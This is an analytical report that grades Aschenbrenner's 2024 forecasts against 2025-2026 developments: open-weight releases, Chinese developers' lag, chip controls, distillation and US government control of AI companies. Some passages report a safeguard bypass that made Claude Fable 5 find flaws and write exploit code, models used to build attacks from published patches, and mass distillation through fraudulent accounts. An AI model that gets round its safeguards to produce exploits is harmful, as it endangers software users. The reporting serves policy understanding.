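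American companies kept releasing model weights, but mostly for models well below their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on Epoch's index. Amazon made a more serious attempt with Ergo, releasing its weights on December 1, 2026. Ergo leads the American open-weight models and is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Chinese developers use free releases to reach customers, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. Techstrong.it reports that wide use then helps them improve the models, which brings more users, and that American companies became more selective because of commercial pressure and safety concerns.

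Whether releasing a model's weights makes commercial sense depends on a company's position. The leader can charge a high price for its best model and would lose that income by giving it away. A company several months behind has less to lose and needs to get noticed. If this is right, Chinese developers will become less generous as they catch up, and there are signs of this. Alibaba has offered several of its Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, according to Mozilla's figures.

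All developers have a safety reason to hold back weights. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Epoch AI later used the model to develop working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

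Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The largest models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which need about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

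### Chinese models inside American companies

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the result of an investigation that had begun in April. The report found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier in performance, and that much of this use is hard to track.

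Their three examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months.

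Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures don't capture the two companies' use of Chinese AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the House report it reviewed.

The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress paid billions to remove it. The comparison works for a model that a company has built deep into its systems, as DoorDash has. It works less well for the risk to data, because a model running on American servers doesn't normally send anything to China, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk. The chairmen still worry that a model might behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

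Their first recommendation is to build American open-weight models that can compete on price and performance. They also want companies and agencies to know which models they are running. They call for more sharing of information about threats, penalties for developers who illicitly extract capabilities from American models, and common rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mozilla recounts that Washington had debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

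The three companies are a small sample, which the committees call illustrative, but broader figures show the same pattern. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter probably attracts people who compare prices, so its ranking overstates open models' share of the whole market. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open ones reached finished products less often.

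### Was the prediction wrong?

The running scorecard marked Aschenbrenner's claim about open-source models "wrong" because, by the scorecard's estimate, the best of them were three to six months behind. CAISI's figure of eight months is longer but would not have changed the grade, because the scorecard's maker had committed to reopening the question only if the gap passed about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models.

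Critics replied that closed models are still clearly better than open ones, and that investors would not put so much money into the closed companies if their lead were worthless. He answered that investors may be paying for a company to be first, even if others follow soon after.

Both sides have a point, because a short lead can be worth a lot of money. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year, and they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned it. Customers evidently paid to have those abilities some months sooner. Cloutier and colleagues also report fears that cheap open models will destroy the closed companies' profits, so investors disagree. In any case, investment reflects expectations about the future, so it can't be used to measure how far behind the open models are now.

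The prediction that open-weight models would fade *failed*. Aschenbrenner expected them to fall further behind the frontier over the next couple of years, but by mid-2026 Epoch's estimate of their average lag had grown only from three months to four, and far more businesses were using them. His more specific prediction, a lag of a couple of years, is *not yet due* because he tied it to the approach of AGI. Even CAISI's longer estimate of the lag would have to triple to reach that figure.

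The second claim, that the best models would stay closed, held. A closed model has led every broad index, and on September 1, 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. This was a fairly safe prediction, because it could fail only if a leading developer released the weights of its main product, or if a trailing developer overtook all the others and then released its own.

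The third claim, that secrecy would deny capability to rivals for long, failed for the ordinary commercial secrecy that companies practised. Only 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek gave away a model that scored as high. Mythos Preview's lead in attack skills has held up better, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 came close that summer. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 suggests that this lead, too, will last for months rather than years. AISI treats such a lead as time for defenders to prepare, which is useful even if short.

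Aschenbrenner could fairly object that he had asked for military-grade secrecy, which no company has adopted, so the verdict on such secrecy is *condition not met*. Military-grade secrecy would protect weights and unpublished methods, but it would not stop distillation, which needs only the answers a model gives customers.

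## China's AI developers, 2025 and 2026

Distillation became a political issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to OpenAI's best and OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Seven months earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted that China would catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. DeepSeek had much less computing power than its American competitors and published most of its methods, so neither outbuilding nor stealing algorithms explains its success very well.

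### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about a sixth as much compute to train as GPT-4. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls, and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments, so a newcomer could not have produced V3 for that amount.

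V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many small networks that uses only a few of them for each word. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Google researchers and others had developed this idea years before, and DeepSeek improved it. Such models tend to select some experts too often and others too rarely. Developers usually correct this with a penalty during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead raised or lowered each expert's chance of selection according to how often it had been used. Another DeepSeek invention, multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier text, so long documents take less memory to process. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The format wasn't new, but few developers had used it successfully to train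 so large a model.

To train R1, DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, had it attempt each one several times, and scored every attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's score is its distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, so a right attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores +3.87, so the model learns most from rare successes. DeepSeek's method, published in February 2024, doesn't need the second large model that the standard method uses to estimate how well an attempt is going.

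DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. This experimental version was called R1-Zero, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The finished R1 also learned from a small set of worked examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable.

DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's o1 that a model could learn to reason like this, but OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied it. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberate distillation but conceded that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Other groups reproduced the R1-Zero effect on small models within weeks of R1's release, which suggests that the method works without answers secretly taken from American models.

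### From one company to several

DeepSeek's lead in China was brief. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 equalled DeepSeek's R1 in April 2025, and a new version of Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November, and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. CAISI judged K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at the time of its release and took it as a sign that more companies were now near the top in China.

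Three Chinese developers had reached the same level in about four months, and none had gone beyond it. Over the same period, the American record rose by about seven points, or half a year's progress. In the second half of 2025, Chinese companies were catching up with one another faster than with American companies.

The lead among Chinese developers changed hands again in 2026, passing to DeepSeek with V4 Pro in April, Z.ai with GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot with Kimi K3 in July. GLM-5.2 impressed Americans partly because it was cheap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. In an announcement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot conceded that K3 was noticeably worse to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

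Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. After DeepSeek stumbled, others took its place. Strategies that target one Chinese company are therefore unlikely to achieve much.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and often copies. He was describing the present, but the first part of his description was also accurate as a forecast. In September 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba were behind Anthropic and OpenAI and about level with Google and xAI. The second tier was by then much stronger than it had been in 2024.

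The forecast that Chinese developers would mostly copy foreign work failed. The example given, Yi-34B, had borrowed Meta's design, but by the end of 2025 developers were also borrowing from China. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Large 3, from the French company Mistral, both had designs much like that of DeepSeek's V3.

### The gap in months

According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese model trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

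Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary more, partly because some of the people making them have an interest in the answer. In a summer interview published by the Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the lead at six to nine months. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, guessed about six. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks had also said in June that it was six to nine months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* recounts that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that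 analysts thought the gap could shrink to "weeks".

| Date | Source | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best at each date | 7 on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| June 2026 | Z.ai's own results | GLM-5.2 | 2 or less |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
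| Summer 2026 | Baker, OpenAI | Best available | About 6 |
| Summer 2026 | Chhabra, Anthropic | Best available | 6 to 9 |

Chinese news outlets tend to give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, which may be the same figure rounded. Such percentages are a poor guide to the lag in time because they depend on where an index sets its zero. On Epoch's index, a model that scores 146 is 2.7% behind one that scores 150, and about three and a half months behind at the current pace. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the lag in months unchanged but reduce the percentage to 0.3%.

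All the figures in the table describe the past, and catching up with the newest American models may take longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated in July that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at the end of December 2026, nearly nine months after its release, if each company stayed on its own trend. The trend for Chinese models as a group put the match in March 2027, 11 months after the release. Neither projection allowed for new chip controls or better defences against distillation.

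Either side may also have stronger models that the public has not seen. The security expert Alex Stamos told Axios it would be arrogant to assume China had nothing better in private. Still, most of the evidence for 2026 fits a Chinese lag of about six months on public tests and perhaps eight months on tests whose questions developers can't see.

Aschenbrenner's prediction that American companies would by default be years ahead failed. He expected a lead equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute, but at the rate of progress he assumed, a seven-month lead is equivalent to only 2 times as much. The prediction fails even if distillation counts as a leak of secrets, for which he made an exception. Chhabra estimated that without distillation the lead would be about 18 months, which is equivalent to 5.7 times as much compute. So if Anthropic is right about what China gained from copying,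 the American lead without it would still have been smaller than Aschenbrenner's lowest figure.

### Too few chips

Aschenbrenner thought electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and that China would have the advantage in electricity. Chinese developers are short of chips, but he was right about the electricity. Chhabra said that China was bringing seven to eight times as much energy online as the United States.

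*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and Chinese owners had become more secretive. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had a reason to say that the controls were working, but Chhabra pointed out that the heads of China's leading AI companies have also complained about a shortage of compute. He added that Z.ai and Moonshot had trouble serving all the customers who wanted GLM-5.2 and K3.

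Chinese developers managed with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about an eighth of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it scored 3 points higher when it came out eight months later. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only about 2.3 in that time. Moonshot must have had better methods than the trend implies, or used American models' answers in place of some of the compute.

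Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. American rules restricted the export of advanced chips to China, but not remote use of chips that stayed in another country. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November 2026, according to Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who interviewed Chhabra and Baker, mentioned a third source, chips smuggled into China.

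To stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips overseas, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for such chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A week later The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule could also delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, until 2027.

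Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are always five months behind on the day they come out. With a release every six months, the lag averages eight months and peaks at 11. With a release every 12 months, it averages 11 and peaks at 17. Other Chinese companies may release models between Moonshot's, which would shorten the national lag, but they face the same rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

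Z.ai has meanwhile tried to make do with smaller models. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three to four times as large.

Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would outbuild the United States is *not yet due*, because it concerns a trillion-dollar cluster that nobody has built. So far, China has stayed close to the United States while building much less.

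### Espionage, distillation and invention

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide what Chinese developers can do into homegrown capabilities and capabilities derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips and distillation as well as espionage, and the evidence for these varies a great deal.

The clearest proven case of espionage is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner quoted. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. He copied them in 2022 and 2023, before Aschenbrenner's essay. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai used stolen weights or stolen training methods.

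Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026 unless security improved. On the public evidence, this prediction *failed*, but that verdict is less certain than the others because successful spying leaves few public traces.

There is more evidence of distillation, though most of it comes from the companies that complain about it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

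| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, operating a computer, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. That would produce the kind of training data OpenAI had tried to protect by hiding o1's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

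Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It didn't publish the records. It also competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls, which it said its findings supported. The accusation may still be true, and Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented the detail about MiniMax's switch. But as Lichtenberg (2026) noted, people had argued for years about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but objects to false accounts and the use of Claude to build a competitor.

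How much the copying helped is much less clear. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies, accounted for under 1% of the exchanges. Baker thought that Chinese researchers would have very capable models without distillation, and that copying gave them "a leg up". Chhabra thought copying roughly halved the American lead. Each company can see only what happens on its own platform, so nobody has a full count. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists other reasons for China's fast progress, including that following is easier than leading.

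Kimi K3 did well at building websites and badly at writing attacks on software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. One possible mechanism is that American companies block many requests for attacks, which would leave few examples for a company training on their models' outputs. However, tuning a model to popular benchmarks would produce much the same pattern.

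A better test may be under way. One of The Business Times' sources said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly why Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5. If Chhabra is right, the gap should approach 18 months as the safeguards improve. If it stays near six months, Chinese developers didn't need distillation much. The chip rule came into force in the same month, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused a slowdown.

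Distillation supports Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument in one respect, because American companies did fail to keep their advantage to themselves, and Chinese companies apparently took some of it without permission. But distillation undermines most of the rest of his argument. The copiers used the American models as customers, so guards and background checks at the companies would not have stopped them. A model trained on a released model's outputs also stays behind it, as Chhabra accepted, whereas stolen weights would let a thief catch up at once. Account checks and product changes seem to be working as a defence, and companies can manage these without a government takeover.

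R1 fits his argument less well, because DeepSeek seems to have found through research an equivalent of OpenAI's most valuable secret. His forecast that China would match American capabilities through theft has no date and is *not yet due*, but theft doesn't explain how China came within six months of the United States.

### What Beijing has funded and directed

The Chinese government has invested in AI, though not on the scale of a race to AGI. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). A separate chip fund from May 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Stanford's 2026 index put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Chinese city governments have also bought into companies. Funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in early 2025.

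In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI at which Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in chips and software and a focus on applications. The "AI Plus" plan, released in August, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Both are signs that Beijing takes AI very seriously, but as a technology to spread through the economy. Chhabra instead reads the Politburo session as a sign that China will repeat its approach in other strategic industries, using heavy subsidies to win market share and then putting pressure on competitors. Such subsidies could do American companies a lot of harm even without a Chinese AGI project.

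Some of the state's instructions have probably slowed Chinese developers down. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. The following month, the newspaper said, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Turning chips away suggests that the government is not trying to reach AGI as soon as possible, and that it may be willing to wait while it builds a domestic chip industry.

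China's leading AI developers compete with one another, and some have sold shares to the public. Beijing has not merged or nationalized them. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, at a valuation of $7 billion, and was worth about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner said the United States should assume it would face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He gave no date, so the prediction is *not yet due*, and no such effort was publicly visible by December 2026. He expected Beijing to react once AI began to automate software engineering and AI revenue surged. Both have happened, so the absence of a crash programme counts somewhat against him. He also compared writing off China in 2024 with writing off Google when ChatGPT appeared, since Google became a serious competitor within a year and a half of concentrating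 on AI. The comparison was good, except that Chinese companies became serious competitors before the state had mobilized.

The state may yet restrain China's AI developers. Chhabra thinks the Party will at some point worry about giving away models that can attack computer systems, including China's own. Limits on open-weight releases would greatly increase state control, but they would make Chinese AI development more cautious and would not amount to the race that Aschenbrenner described.

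## Government control of AI companies, 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had merged or taken over its leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner expected some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies combined under it. A government can control companies by owning them, directing them through contracts, or regulating them. In 2025 and 2026, the US government bought services from most of the leading developers but owned none of them. But in June 2026, a Commerce Department order took the world's highest-scoring public model out of use for 18 days.

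### Private money and small contracts in 2025

On January 21, 2025, his second day in office, President Donald Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to present Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The money was private. According to OpenAI's announcement, the first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and SoftBank was responsible for the finances. Trump offered help with permits and electricity. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for such projects. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't want guarantees.

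Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. As long as private investors pay for clusters of Stargate's size, AI companies have much less reason to ask Congress for money, and Congress has less leverage over them.

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes for military use. Each was worth up to $200 million, for a total of at most $800 million, less than a thousandth of a trillion dollars. The agreements resembled Aschenbrenner's picture of AI companies dealing with the Defense Department as Boeing does, but the Pentagon was paying for new uses of models that four competing companies were building anyway.

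The Genesis Mission came closest to the atomic bomb project in its language. In an executive order of November 24, 2025, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and told the Energy Department to link its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The aim is discoveries in fields such as medicine, energy and materials, not AGI. Converge Digest pointed out that the order set milestones, the last of them after 270 days, in August 2026, but named no budget and no measurable scientific results. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. This barely counts, if at all, as the start of The Project, because the companies stayed separate and did not share their best models.

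Meanwhile, the administration generally sought to limit regulation of AI companies. Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Another order, published in December (Federal Register, 2025), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and select those that a federal task force should challenge.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

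The US government's first attempt to coerce a frontier AI company was over contract terms. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but by early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree and threatened two penalties if he refused.

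One threat was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies accept government orders and prioritize them over other customers' orders. The Pentagon would have used it to obtain Claude on its own terms, though lawyers disagreed about whether the Act could force a company to supply a product it didn't offer. The other was to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for spying or sabotage. Military contractors would then have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

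Using the Act would have been a real step towards The Project, which Aschenbrenner predicted, because it would have given the state power over how a company's model may be used. Hegseth instead chose the label, under which the state gives up using the model. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued after the label became official in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while the case went on.

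The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because other companies were only months behind or even ahead. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, roughly the lead Aschenbrenner expected, the Pentagon would have lost abilities it couldn't buy elsewhere, and the argument for compulsion would have been much stronger. Anthropic could also afford to refuse, since its revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year and the full $200 million ceiling was only 1.4% of that. The label was the more serious threat because Anthropic could lose other companies' business over it.

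The Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight leading AI companies to run their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Military use of AI was growing quickly, but with several suppliers rather than one.

### A voluntary order

By then officials were also worried about models the public could buy. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order requesting access to such models 90 days before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before it was due. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the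 way of that lead.

The president signed a milder version on June 2, without a ceremony. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows companies to volunteer a model with advanced attack capabilities for government examination for up to 30 days before wider release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the text forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement. Officials had until August 1 to work out the voluntary procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

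Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called even this version a "fundamental shift" from the earlier hands-off approach. That description is accurate, but the drafting contradicted Aschenbrenner's theory in one respect. He expected rivalry with China to push the state into taking charge of AI, but Trump cited that rivalry as his reason for rejecting a stronger role for the state.

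### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Trump signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to impose one on a single company.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for cyber defence. On June 12, the department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied inside the United States too, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export wherever it happens. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.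 *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for all users, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

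In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The two accounts could both be true, since Anthropic was defending the model and the official was criticizing the company's conduct. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger, but its claim about the other models is specific, and government testers could easily check it. If the claim is correct, foreign attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report from a Chinese model, despite the controls.

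On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic says the government's testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

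The return came with conditions. In a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

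- Government testers get early access to important new models and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious ways round the safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It sets aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a shared but voluntary standard.

It was less clear how this addressed the original concern about foreigners, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department on that point.

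At the government's request, but without an order, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and sold it only to a small group of approved customers. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The June episode meets half of the test for government control, because the order gave the state power over what a company could release but not over what it trained. The order did not last, but the commitments to the government may work much like a rule, since Anthropic knows that the department can send another letter. The events of June fit Aschenbrenner's ironic use of the word "voluntarily".

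They fit his idea of a planned national effort less well. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the case showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer, which would have let the company know in advance what it was allowed to sell.

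### Proposals for a public stake

Government ownership became a serious topic in the same month, mostly for other reasons. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", who would become partners in the AI companies. He said he had already raised the idea with them, according to Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. One version was a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). In July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

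In a September 28 interview with *TIME*, Trump said no to nationalizing AI companies. Asked about taking shares in them, as the government had done with the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a government stake in the company. By early December, neither the White House nor any frontier company had announced a deal.

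A deal on the Intel model would not give the government much control. The government acquired about 10% of Intel in August 2025 without a seat on the board, and Trump values the stake mainly for its profit, which he put at about $60 billion. A 5% stake in an AI company worth $1 trillion would bring the public $50 billion, but a shareholder with 5% can't stop a training run or move the researchers to a guarded site. Aschenbrenner also expected the state to pay for AI, whereas these proposals would have the AI companies pay the state.

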